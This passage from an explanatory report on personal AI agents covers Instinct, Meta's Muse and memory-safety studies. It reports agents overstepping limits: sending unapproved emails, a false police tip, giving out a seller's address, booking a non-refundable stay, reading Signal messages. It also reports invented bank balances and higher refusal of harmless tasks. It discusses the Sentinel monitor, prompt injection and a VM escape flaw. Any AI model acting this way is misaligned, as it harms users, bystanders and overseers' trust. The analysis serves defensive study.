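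Users can also have the Google data deleted by closing their Instinct account. The policy's section on Google data gives no period after which copies are deleted without a request, so someone who only disconnects should assume that the copies remain. Instinct says users can revoke access through its settings or by asking the assistant. They can also do so in their Google account settings, which does not depend on Instinct's software or on a model interpreting the request correctly.

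The new policy answers some of the criticism, but the licence is in the terms of service, a separate document, so revising the policy did not in itself withdraw it. The company didn't respond to TechCrunch before publication, and afterwards told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously. Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in the subject, argues that this reply is no substitute for a public account of how Instinct retains data, deletes it and restricts actions. The deletion tool and the training exclusion are more useful than the statement, because users can test the tool and hold the company to the exclusion.

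### Two messages to law enforcement

Stanton's email was harmless by her own account. Two other cases from 2026 involved recipients who might have acted on what they received.

In September a user alleged that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their linked Gmail account without permission, according to the Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026). It should be possible to check the claim, because a real email would normally leave a copy in the account's sent folder and the ChatGPT conversation would show what led to it. If the user had asked ChatGPT to seek approval for every action, an email sent without an approval card would point to a serious fault in the approval step. If the user had chosen "Allow all actions", or had once pressed "Always allow" for sending email, the software may have worked as designed, and the fault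 would lie in the model's judgement or in an unclear explanation of what the setting allowed.

The second case is much better documented. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

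Anthropic had little to gain from making this up, and the police response supports what it reported. Stanton's report is less complete, but she is a named witness describing her own account, and the company announced changes after she complained. The FBI allegation is the weakest of the three and shouldn't be used to estimate how often assistants contact the authorities.

The evidence for the police tip is strong, but the incident is less relevant to personal assistants because it happened during testing and there was no user whose wishes the model had misread. It does show that a model can send a message through a web form as easily as by email, so an approval step on the email tool alone would not have caught it. Such a message can also go unnoticed for a long time, even at a company that studies its models' behaviour. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal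 evaluations.

### Whether drafting is safe and sending is not

The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) argues that reading is recoverable, because a user can decide later that the assistant saw too much, but that sending is not, because someone else has by then seen a message in the user's name. It therefore treats an assistant that sends messages as acting as the user, and one that only drafts them as a tool.

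The argument is right about sending. Gmail's "undo send" button works only because Gmail holds each message for a few seconds before sending it. An assistant could hold its messages longer, say fifteen minutes, and notify the user in the meantime. The user could then stop many mistakes, but not while asleep or on a plane. A correction sent after the message arrives can't remove what the recipient has already learned from it.

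However, letting an assistant read email is riskier than this argument suggests. Vo could withdraw her permission but could not take back the emails that Instinct had already copied, and under the current policy a user who opts out of training cannot undo what earlier models learned. An assistant can also act on what it reads. One tester, Anita Kirkovska, found that Instinct had taken a sign-up code from her email to complete a restaurant booking. Many websites treat access to an inbox as proof of identity, so an assistant that can read email and use a browser may be able to get into accounts its user never connected. Another tester deleted his account after seeing how easily someone could manipulate the assistant by email.

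A draft can also cause harm. It may contain a wrong price or a confidential detail from another conversation, and a user in a hurry may send it anyway. The recipient is then no better off than if the agent had sent it. Drafting gives someone who knows the context a chance to notice the error, but this check becomes less useful as the user has more drafts to review. A chatbot's drafts have the same weakness, although the user has a little more time to think while copying the text into an email and choosing the recipient.

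The harm an email could do to other people depends more on its recipient and contents than on whether the user or the assistant sent it. A note confirming lunch can at worst cause some confusion, but a false tip about a murder can waste an investigator's time or, if it names someone, bring suspicion on an innocent person. When users loosen an assistant's permissions, they can accept risks to their own reputation, but they can't accept risks on behalf of the people it writes to.

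Requiring approval for every message would have prevented Stanton's email, but it would also remove much of what users want from the product. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, says the appeal of an agent is that you can ask it to find information, write an email and send it, whereas a chatbot would stop at the draft. Arranging a dinner for six people may take twenty short messages. If the user must approve each one, the assistant saves some typing but still interrupts the user twenty times, and the restaurant may give the table away if a reply waits three hours for approval.

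Google's experimental assistant CC avoids the problem because it can email only its own user, according to Google Labs. Even if someone adds it to a group conversation, it replies to the user privately. This suits a daily briefing or a summary, but not the dinner, where other people need to hear from the assistant.

A more useful rule for an assistant like Instinct would base approval on who receives a message and what it could lead to. The user could approve the dinner once, with a list of guests and a range of dates, and let the assistant write to those people about that subject. Software outside the model would hold for approval any message to a new recipient or a public authority, and any message with an attachment. It would treat web forms the same way. The software can enforce the guest list exactly, but it can't reliably detect when a message strays from the subject, so some bad messages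 to approved people would still get through.

Instinct also makes phone calls for its users, which are harder to control in this way because nobody can approve each sentence before the assistant speaks it. The user can set limits beforehand, such as the latest acceptable time and the largest deposit. The software can refuse to release a card payment for a larger deposit, but it can't take back what the assistant has already told the restaurant.

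## Meta's Muse: a personal agent released to the general public

Instinct was still invitation-only when its testers complained about it. About two weeks later, on 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal assistant for anyone in the United States aged 18 or over, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. It works on iPhones, Android phones and the web, and most of its features are free.

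Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an assistant that people message much as they would a friend, in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, for example over the price of a used car. It can also order groceries and call customer service lines, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). For this work it needs access to users' accounts, including email, calendars, finance, health and smart home apps, according to SiliconANGLE. Muse keeps working after users close the app, and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval.

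Muse remembers details a user mentioned only once and makes suggestions without being asked. In Meta's example, it turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggests a menu for a dinner party, and recalls the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Users can tell it to forget specific things.

Meta promoted Muse heavily to users of its social networks, and it grew fast. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reported for Reuters that by mid-November people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times and around a quarter of those with accounts came back each day. *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*, from 96.7 KISS FM, gives estimates of 14 million downloads and 11.2 million accounts but gives no source for them. If the account estimate and the daily rate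 are both about right, nearly 3 million people use Muse every day.

### The virtual machine and Sentinel

OpenClaw's users have to isolate the agent from the rest of their computer themselves, and many don't. Meta does this for Muse's users by running each user's agent on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. The machine also holds the user's data and the sign-in details for connected services, and Meta says no other user's agent can reach it.

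A second agent, Sentinel, also runs there, separated from Muse at the system level. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. SiliconANGLE explains that Sentinel checks whatever is about to leave the machine against existing policies, which are rules authorising certain actions. It can let the action through, stop it or ask the user.

Sentinel is therefore a kind of approval gate, but it covers everything Muse sends out, including what Muse types into a website, rather than a single tool. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions, and a model can misinterpret its input. According to Mathrubhumi, prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch.

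Muse can use passwords and payment details without its model receiving them. Mathrubhumi describes encrypted vaults and "surrogate tokens". In such a system, the model works with a stand-in for the password, and software outside the model swaps in the real one when the website requires it. An attacker who tricked the model into revealing everything in its context window would get the stand-in, not the password. Meta says this also protects passwords that users type into Muse's browser themselves.

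*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a technical account by a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, is meant to help users judge how much they can trust the system. Much of that trust depends on what Meta can see. The company says it doesn't share conversations or the data on the virtual machine with its advertising systems, but it may train its AI models on users' interactions with Muse unless they opt out.

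Meta also announced a "Confidential VM" for later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". The version released in September lacked this encryption, though Meta's own rules may have kept its staff out of users' machines.

### Following one purchase

Suppose a user asks Muse to buy a pair of hiking boots for under $150. Based on Meta's description, the purchase would go roughly like this.

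1. **Search.** Muse opens the browser on its virtual machine and visits several shops. Each request goes out to the internet, so Sentinel checks it. Ordinary browsing presumably matches an existing policy and needs no approval from the user.
2. **Sign-in.** Muse picks a pair and opens the login page. The password comes from secure storage, and the model doesn't see it.
3. **Approval.** Muse puts the boots in the basket and asks the user to confirm, because Meta treats purchases as sensitive actions.
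4. **Payment.** Link, a payment service from the company Stripe, generates a card number that works only once. The shop never receives the number of the user's real card.
5. **Record.** The purchase appears in a log, where the user can see everything Muse has done and plans to do.

If thieves later break into the shop's database, the card number they find there is useless. The design helps much less if Muse has chosen the wrong size. Sentinel can check whether Muse may buy boots from this shop, but it has no obvious way to check whether the boots will fit, so the user has to notice the mistake at the third step. Link's purchase protections include free returns on eligible purchases, which would make this particular mistake cheap to fix.

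The shop also has to accept an agent as a customer. Amazon doesn't let Muse shop on its site, and the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase has said the bank won't let agents into customers' accounts (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, Fortune).

### An address given to a buyer, and a booking in Airbnb

Later in September, a user named Matt Robb let Muse handle something he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a time for the buyer to collect the item. According to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Robb hadn't realised anyone was coming. Robb posted screenshots of the exchange, and Meta said it was investigating.

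Sood notes that Muse may have overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. The second possibility is in some ways more worrying, because it wouldn't require a malfunction. A person who tells an assistant to sell a bicycle has arguably agreed to all the usual steps of selling one, including telling the buyer where to collect it. If Sentinel had a policy that covered messages about the listing, it would have covered the one with the address, and Robb would have given permission without thinking about what it included.

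If Robb had used a chatbot to draft the same messages, he would have had to send the address himself, and he would have known to expect a visitor. Meta could let users decide when to share their address without asking them to approve every message in a negotiation. The software has the user's home address, so it could hold any message that contains it, whatever the task, until the user approves. This would add one prompt to a sale, at the point when the user has the most reason to check who the buyer is.

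In the other case, a Meta employee reported in an internal post that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). Muse is supposed to check with the user before any purchase, so either the check failed or the employee agreed to something without realising it was a booking. Meta told Fortune that its employees have access to different versions of Muse from the public, with some functions that aren't available elsewhere, so the fault may never have reached ordinary users.

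If it did, they would probably have had to pay. Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, Paul reported, and the protections Meta lists for Link mostly concern goods that arrive damaged, get lost or are returned.

### A flaw in the virtual machine, and people making the calls

Meta's promise that no one else's agent can reach a user's machine depends on the software that keeps the machines apart. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that Meta had to hurry to fix a flaw in that software shortly before the launch. The flaw allowed a "VM escape", in which a program inside a virtual machine gets out and reaches the system around it. It could have let a Muse user get into sensitive internal databases at Meta.

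Running agents in the cloud moves this risk from the user to the company. An agent that misbehaves on a user's laptop can damage what is on that laptop. A single flaw of this kind in a data centre that serves millions of people could expose far more, though a company with Meta's resources is also much better at finding and fixing it than someone running an agent on a Mac mini at home. Meta did fix this flaw in time. The episode is mainly a reason to treat the isolation as strong but fallible, and to connect only the accounts Muse needs.

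Some information leaves the virtual machine by design. According to *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026), contractors had placed some of the phone calls that users made through Muse. The report drew on internal posts in which Meta's staff raised privacy concerns.

A human caller may well do a better job than a synthetic voice. But calls to a bank or an airline often start with identity checks, and the caller needs the customer's details to pass them. A user who thinks only software will handle the call might supply a date of birth or booking reference that they would hesitate to give a stranger. Sentinel can't solve this problem by approving or blocking the call, because the user needs to know, before agreeing to the call, that a person may make it.

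### How Muse read Signal messages

In November Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Many of the posts came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds the agent. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to reply to a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She said she had not given it access to other apps, and she called the reminder "an extreme privacy violation".

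Signal encrypts each message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's devices can decrypt it, and not even Signal can read it. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and often shows the first lines in a notification. On Android, an app can read the text of other apps' notifications if the user gives it access. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that Muse could read Signal messages this way without breaking Signal's encryption.

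Reuters worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's impact on society, to try to reproduce what the employee had described. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. On an Android phone, Muse got the text from notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with the accessibility tools that Apple provides for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

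The tests show that the routes also existed for people outside Meta. The tests are weaker evidence of how often Muse uses those routes without being asked, because the testers told it to read the messages and the employee had not.

A Meta employee found that Muse had notification access on Android by default. But a Meta spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. The company later told Fortune that Android users have to opt in to notification access, and that Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

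Both accounts could be true of different versions of the app. They could also be true of the same version if people accept a series of permissions during setup and Muse then uses all of them unless told otherwise. Someone who taps "allow" for notifications during setup is probably thinking about reminders from Muse, not messages from a sister.

The permission also undermines one of the controls that Meta advertises. Users choose which apps to connect through a tool called Connector, and they may reasonably assume that Muse can read only those apps. In the tests, Muse bypassed Connector and used the broader permissions from setup. An Android user who wants to stop Muse from reading Signal messages has to turn off Muse's notification access in the phone's settings, or set Signal to hide message text in notifications. On a Mac, hiding the text in notifications wouldn't be enough, since an agent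 that takes screenshots can read whatever is in an open window.

In the week of the Reuters report, Apple changed the Mac's operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data, after a columnist at Inc. Magazine accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. According to Bot Mutiny, the update restricts the accessibility route and adds permissions specifically for agents. The operating system is a better place for these limits than Muse's own settings, because limits there apply to every company's agent and don't depend on the agent behaving well.

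### Bank balances that may not exist

Another employee had been getting messages from Muse about tides and fishing weather. One day it added, "BTW, two bank updates", and gave balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared that the figures belonged to somebody else. Colleagues reported messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. One said Muse had offered to message a seller about a coffee table, drawing on what the employee called "not my conversation".

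Either Muse was mixing up its users or it was making things up. Reuters could not establish which.

In early November a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the feedback group that Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response. He wrote that the invented messages tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics, like finances/security/safety". Other users had received updates on Bitcoin balances.

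The explanation makes sense given how such assistants work. A language model produces text only when something prompts it. In a chat, that is the user's question, but when an assistant speaks first, the software has to supply the prompt. If that prompt is in effect a request for something the user would want to know, and nothing has happened since yesterday, the honest response is to say nothing. A model under pressure to be helpful may instead produce a plausible update, and news about money is something people want to hear promptly.

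Nobody can tell from the figures alone whether they are real, since a model can generate an exact amount like $2,722.58 as easily as $2,700. Meta could compare them with the accounts its users had connected, but outsiders can't. Roberts said that many of the messages employees had taken for account mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them. Since Roberts said only "many", some may not have been hallucinations. Ma writes that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but doesn't name who confirmed them.

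It seems more likely that the agent invented the bank balances than that it leaked them, since the engineer's account would also explain the Bitcoin updates and the machines are supposed to be separate. The coffee table is harder to judge. Nobody outside Meta can rule out a leak until the company publishes what it checked.

For the person who receives it, an invented balance is less serious than a stranger's real one, but it can still do harm. Chatbots also make up facts, but usually in answer to a question, when the user is paying attention. Muse has access to real accounts, so users have good reason to believe an unprompted update about money and might pay a bill because of it. Meta could reduce the problem by checking Muse's messages to the user as well as its actions on the internet. Before Muse reports a balance or an order, software could check that it appears in a record from a connected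 account. The employee had not connected a bank, so this check would have blocked the message.

Roberts called the examples Reuters had found "isolated incidents". Two dozen posts can't confirm or refute that, because they come from a group that exists to collect problems and it is unknown how many employees used Muse without trouble. Even if only one in 10,000 of Muse's daily users received a false or misdirected message, that would be nearly 300 people a day.

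### What Sentinel could have stopped

Sentinel checks only what leaves the virtual machine, so it has little effect on the content Muse receives or the replies Muse gives its user.

| Incident | Could Sentinel have prevented it? | What else would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address given to a Marketplace buyer | Yes, unless an earlier permission covered the message | A separate approval whenever a message contains the home address |
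| Airbnb stay | Yes, by holding the booking for approval | An approval screen that states the price and that the stay is non-refundable |
| Human callers | Only by blocking the call | Telling the user that a person may make the call |
| Virtual machine flaw | Probably not, because Sentinel runs inside the machine that the flaw opened | Outside testing, and less valuable data within reach |
| Signal reminder | No: Muse was reading, and then wrote to its own user | Narrower permissions on the phone or computer |
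| Bank balances and orders, if invented | No: a false message to the user is not an action on the internet | Checking each claim against a record |
| Bank balances and orders, if from other accounts | Probably not, if the mix-up happened in systems outside the machine | Tests that look for one user's data in another user's account |

Meta built Sentinel to prevent incidents like the two at the top, but they happened anyway. More approval prompts would have helped in both cases, though Anthropic's figures on automatic approval suggest that users would also have become more likely to approve requests out of habit. Even a perfect version of Sentinel would not have addressed the employees' other complaints.

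### People who never signed up

A Meta product read the message from the employee's sister without her consent, though she had sent it to only one person, on Signal, an app that people choose for its privacy. Signal users can set their messages to disappear after a time, but the timer doesn't delete a copy or summary that an assistant has saved in its memory.

In normal use, Muse collects information about people other than its user. For the dinner party example in Meta's launch announcement, Muse has to remember what several friends can't eat, which may reveal an illness or a religion. A user's inbox contains letters from relatives, their calendar shows whom they meet, and a Marketplace sale includes the buyer's name and messages. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that 3.9 billion users of Meta's services could feed Muse's memory of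 friends, family and contacts. That is an upper limit, since most of them don't know anyone who uses Muse yet. The privacy group EPIC also criticizes Meta's data collection in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*.

People have always remembered things about their friends and kept address books and diaries without asking permission. Anyone who tells a friend about an allergy expects the friend to remember it. With an assistant, however, the information goes to a company's servers, where software can search it and combine it with everything else the user knows about the same person. People also choose what to write in an address book, while Muse may record a detail that neither friend thought worth keeping.

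All the controls Meta describes belong to the user, who can read the log, disconnect an account, opt out of training or tell Muse to forget something. A friend who wants Muse to forget them has to know that the user has Muse and ask the user to do it.

The virtual machines give non-users some protection. If forty people who know the same doctor all use Muse, each person's machine holds some information about her, but nobody can combine it into one profile as long as the machines stay separate. The planned Confidential VM would strengthen this protection by shutting out Meta too. But this added privacy for users would also prevent Meta from searching the machines for information about the doctor, so the company couldn't act on a request from her and she would depend on the goodwill of the forty users.

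### Montana's investigation

On 23 November Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multistate investigation into Muse, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). He did not name the other states. His office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which is a formal request for documents and not a finding that Meta broke the law. Attorneys general use these demands before they decide whether to sue.

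The demand covers how Meta uses data from Muse's users, whether minors use the product and how well its age checks work. It also covers the creation of any profile or page "for every person in the user's life", so the investigation extends to people without an account. The legal issue under Montana's consumer protection laws is whether Meta failed to keep its product safe and secure.

96.7 KISS FM mentions a further allegation, that Muse exposed details such as bank balances through shared chat links. This would be a more ordinary fault than the ones the employees described, because many websites have leaked data through links that strangers could open. It would also be easier to prove, because someone could open a link and check whether it shows another person's data.

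Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has cited Muse's protections in dismissing calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have reason to build safe products because they need consumers' trust and want to avoid legal risk. The terms of service weaken the legal incentive by making users responsible for the agent's actions. An investigation by several states partly restores it, because Meta's contract with its users doesn't bind an attorney general.

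Meta has 30 days to respond, so its answer is due in late December. If the states obtain the records behind the employees' reports, they could check whether any Muse user had $2,722.58 at Capital One, which Reuters could not do.

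## Experiments on how ordinary memories make agents less safe

Muse is useful partly because of what it remembers. In 2026, several research groups tested whether memory itself makes agents less safe by comparing agents with and without it when nobody was attacking them. Incidents like those at Meta can't show this, because nobody can rerun the same weeks with the memory switched off. Two of the three main studies used harmless records of routine work and conversation. The third added records that contained mistakes.

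### The same requests, with more and more in memory

In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The first were office assistants that answered an organisation's email and retrieved past correspondence that might be relevant to each new message. The second were tool-using agents that ran on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, and kept their memory as notes in plain text files.

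The researchers first counted an assistant's violations as it worked through months of email, using 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations increased, but they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

They therefore kept the requests fixed and changed only the memory. They fed the first 200 interactions into an empty memory, froze it and gave the assistant 40 test emails. Then they reset everything, fed in the first 400 interactions and gave it the same 40 emails, and so on. The assistant couldn't save the test emails to memory, so one test had no effect on the next. The same model also answered each email with no memory.

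A reply counted as a memory-induced violation if it met three conditions. A second language model, acting as judge, had to rate the reply unsafe, for example because it leaked private information or made a promise the assistant had no authority to make. The judge also had to rate the reply safe when the assistant answered the same email without memory. The unsafe content had to match something the assistant had retrieved. The violation rate is the share of the 40 emails whose replies met all three conditions.

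The researchers ran eight memory designs on a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar's office and real Enron mailboxes. In the two simulations, violation rates typically rose to 30% to 50% for designs that searched the whole history for similar text. The rate for a design that kept only the most recent messages stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. The Enron rates were lower, at roughly 5% to 15%, but also rose. These figures overstate how often a working assistant would fail, because the researchers chose test emails that had made at least one design fail in a pilot run. With randomly chosen emails, the rates were even lower, but they still rose.

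### Information from one context surfacing in another

In one of the paper's examples, a medical practice's assistant has stored notes about Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. When Patient B, who is also diabetic, asks about medication, the assistant includes details from Patient A's records in its reply. The search has worked as designed, since the two patients' emails are similar. A new assistant can't make this mistake because it has no other patients' records to find, but each added patient makes a misleading match more likely.

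The same thing happened between organisations in an Enron test. When a committee of outside creditors asked about the company's portfolio, the assistant gave them a count of active transactions from an internal email.

Memory designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have higher violation rates than those that retrieved the original text. In one case, an email offered an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another offered a colleague £25,000. The memory design combined them into a note that European staff receive £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

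A longer memory also contains later events, so the rise might have come from what happened late in the simulation and not from the amount stored. To check this, the researchers shuffled the interactions before feeding them in, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. After a full shuffle, a longer memory holds more interactions but a similar mix of early and late ones. The rates still rose for several designs, which largely rules out the order of events as the explanation. However, the rate for a design that stores memories in a tree structure dropped substantially after the full shuffle.

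A bigger weakness is that the judge overcounted violations. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 that the judge had labelled memory-induced violations. For the registrar's office, the annotator confirmed only 29%. In one rejected case, the judge had labelled it a leak when the assistant gave a student their own records. The annotator found no memory-induced violations that the judge had missed, so the reported rates are upper limits.

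Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rates equally at every memory length and so can't create a trend. That is plausible for most of the errors, but less plausible for cases like the student's. An assistant that has stored more about a student can repeat the student's own details back more often, which gives the judge more chances to make this mistake. Such cases made up 16% of the disagreements, so they probably account for only part of the rise.

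The researchers also built a monitor that checks the request and the retrieved memories for mismatches before the assistant writes anything, such as a request about one person and a memory about another. It caught 97.0% of the labelled violations at the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar's office. But its overall scores imply that only about 54% of its warnings at the practice and 40% at the office were correct, and the labels it was predicting were often wrong. It raises too many false alarms to justify refusing requests. It would be more useful for deciding when to answer again without the memory, which does little harm if the warning is false.

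### Safety instructions that lose influence

The tool-using agents failed differently. For example, a developer asks an agent to write a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note on how to run the script. Weeks later, the developer asks for the check again, and the agent exposes passwords while following its note. The note was in the agent's memory the whole time, but the agent has since stored a large amount of unrelated material.

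To test this, the researchers gave agents 20 tasks of this kind and added between zero and 20,000 tokens of routine notes to their memory. (Tokens are the short pieces into which models divide text, and 20,000 of them come to roughly 15,000 words.) The passwords were unique strings, so software could search for them in the agent's replies, files and logs, with no need for a judge. The paper's chart, read in the order of its legend, gives these violation rates:

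| Model and platform | No added notes | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% | 0% | 15% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenClaw | 0% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 0% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SecLaw | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SecLaw | 0% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
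| GPT-5.4, SecLaw | 0% | 5% | 15% | 30% |

Every combination was worse with 20,000 tokens than with none, and no agent pointed out the danger. The differences between models are much less certain, because with 20 tasks, a single task changes the rate by five percentage points. According to the paper's text, Haiku's rate rose most on both platforms and Opus's least, but this doesn't match the chart.

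Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two causes. As the memory grows, safety instructions make up a smaller part of what the model is processing and influence it less. The notes may also make passwords seem routine, since they describe ordinary work with settings and services. The experiment can't separate the two causes because all the added notes were of this kind. Adding notes on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have helped, since only the first explanation predicts that they would cause leaks too. Either way, the model still had its safety instructions, whereas in the case Summer Yue described, compaction removed her instruction altogether.

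### A personal history that makes a harmful request look legitimate

Memory can also affect whether a model refuses. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a user whose history included hiking. When the user made a dangerous request, the model took it for a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. The researchers built a test called PS-Bench to measure how often this happens.

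Researchers stored long, harmless conversation histories for ten fictional people in five memory systems, each combined with five language models. They then made harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm, abuse and financial crime. The system retrieved three memories for each request. A comparison version received the same requests and general instructions but no personal information.

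Memory raised the average rate of harmful compliance across categories in all 25 combinations. GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of requests without memory and with 24.5% to 29.3% with it, depending on the memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%. The paper's headline range, an increase of 15.8% to 243.7%, is relative to each model's rate without memory. The smallest increase was under four percentage points and the largest was about 22.

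The content of the memories mattered more than their number. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, compliance with harmful requests rose mainly for related kinds of harm and stayed level or fell for the others. This supports the idea that relevant memories make a harmful request look reasonable. The OpenClaw agents, by contrast, became less safe even when their memory held only many unrelated notes.

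The agents in PS-Bench were effectively chatbots with a memory. They used no tools and answered one request at a time, so the worst they could do was give the user harmful text.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) did test agents with tools, and found a modest effect in the opposite direction. The study began 176 tasks with a short self-description that mentioned an office job, reading, films and occasional travel. With this description, DeepSeek 3.2 refused 56.8% of harmful tasks, up from 47.7% without it, and it refused 61.9% when the description also mentioned a mental health condition. But several models also refused more harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks with no description and 46.0% when the description mentioned the condition, so people who disclose a condition may get less help with ordinary requests.

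Both findings can be right. A liking for films doesn't justify any particular harmful request, while PS-Bench retrieved memories for their relevance. Yildirim's description was also part of the request rather than stored memory.

An agent's records of its own work may matter more once it has tools. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe in risky situations. Their explanation is that such experience consists mostly of ways to get things done, so it strengthens a tendency to act instead of refusing.

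### Mistakes that build up in memory

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models memories that mixed correct entries with misleading ones, such as a forum post that recommended coffee for migraines and left out the medical cautions. An attacker could plant such entries, but an assistant could also pick them up from a carelessly written website. The study tests how models cope with a flawed memory but doesn't measure how often ordinary use produces one.

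Nine models answered questions in three rounds, and the system saved each answer to memory before the next round. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe but inconvenient answers. On the 108 question-and-answer cases, the models gave unsafe answers 76% of the time on average in the first round. By the third round, the rate had stayed about the same without the user's feedback, at 75%, but rose to 86% with it.

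A control without memory suggests that the memory caused much of the problem in these cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of first-round questions without memory and 67% with it. In the other 83 cases, where agents carried out tasks with tools, the contaminated memory seems to have added little to the failures of the two models that Xie and colleagues tested with this control. Qwen3-32B failed in 78% of these cases in the first round without memory and in 77% with it. Its failures without memory still rose to 89% by the third round, probably because the later tasks were harder.

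When the agents could correct their memory, their average unsafe rate on questions in the third round fell from 75% to 35% without feedback and from 86% to 50% with feedback. But the agents also received a web search tool for these questions, so some of the improvement may have come from looking up the answers. In the tool tasks, where they could correct their memory but had no added web search, the rate fell only from 84% to 76%.

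A model has to recognise a mistake before it can correct it, and most models became less accurate at recognising mistakes over the three rounds. An agent that can edit its memory can also replace a true entry with a false one, so a product that allows editing should keep the old version of each entry.

### From simulated memories to products

The OpenClaw result probably carries over best to real use, because the researchers used the real software and could detect leaks without a judge. But they supplied the added notes themselves, and a real user's notes would be more varied.

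The figures from the simulated registrar's office are a weaker guide to personal assistants. The simulation deliberately included students with similar names, such as James Wong and James Wang, which makes mix-ups more likely. One assistant also served many people, as a company's service agent does. A personal assistant normally has one user, and the danger is that it will carry something from one part of that person's life into another.

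The CIMemories test covers this second case by giving a model a fictional person's details and asking it to write to, for example, a landlord or a bank. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model trained to be more helpful may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model's leakage rate on this test reached about 26% after 48 tasks, while special training kept it below 5%. The rate counts whether a detail has ever leaked, so it can't fall as tasks accumulate.

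Products also differ in how they use memory. *PersistBench* (2026) reports, based on instructions that outsiders extracted from the systems, that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to load a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. Such an assistant can bring up someone's health in a work email even without a bad search result, because the information is already in the context window. The experiments also mostly left out the filters and approval gates that a product may have. Sentinel, for instance, might stop a leaked password from leaving Muse's virtual machine, but it wouldn't necessarily identify an inheritance dispute as private.

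The studies therefore provide stronger evidence that memory can make agents less safe than for any estimate of how often it does. A company could measure how often this happens with its own assistant by running it on the same requests with memory on and off, and having people check the judge's decisions.

### What the fixes cost

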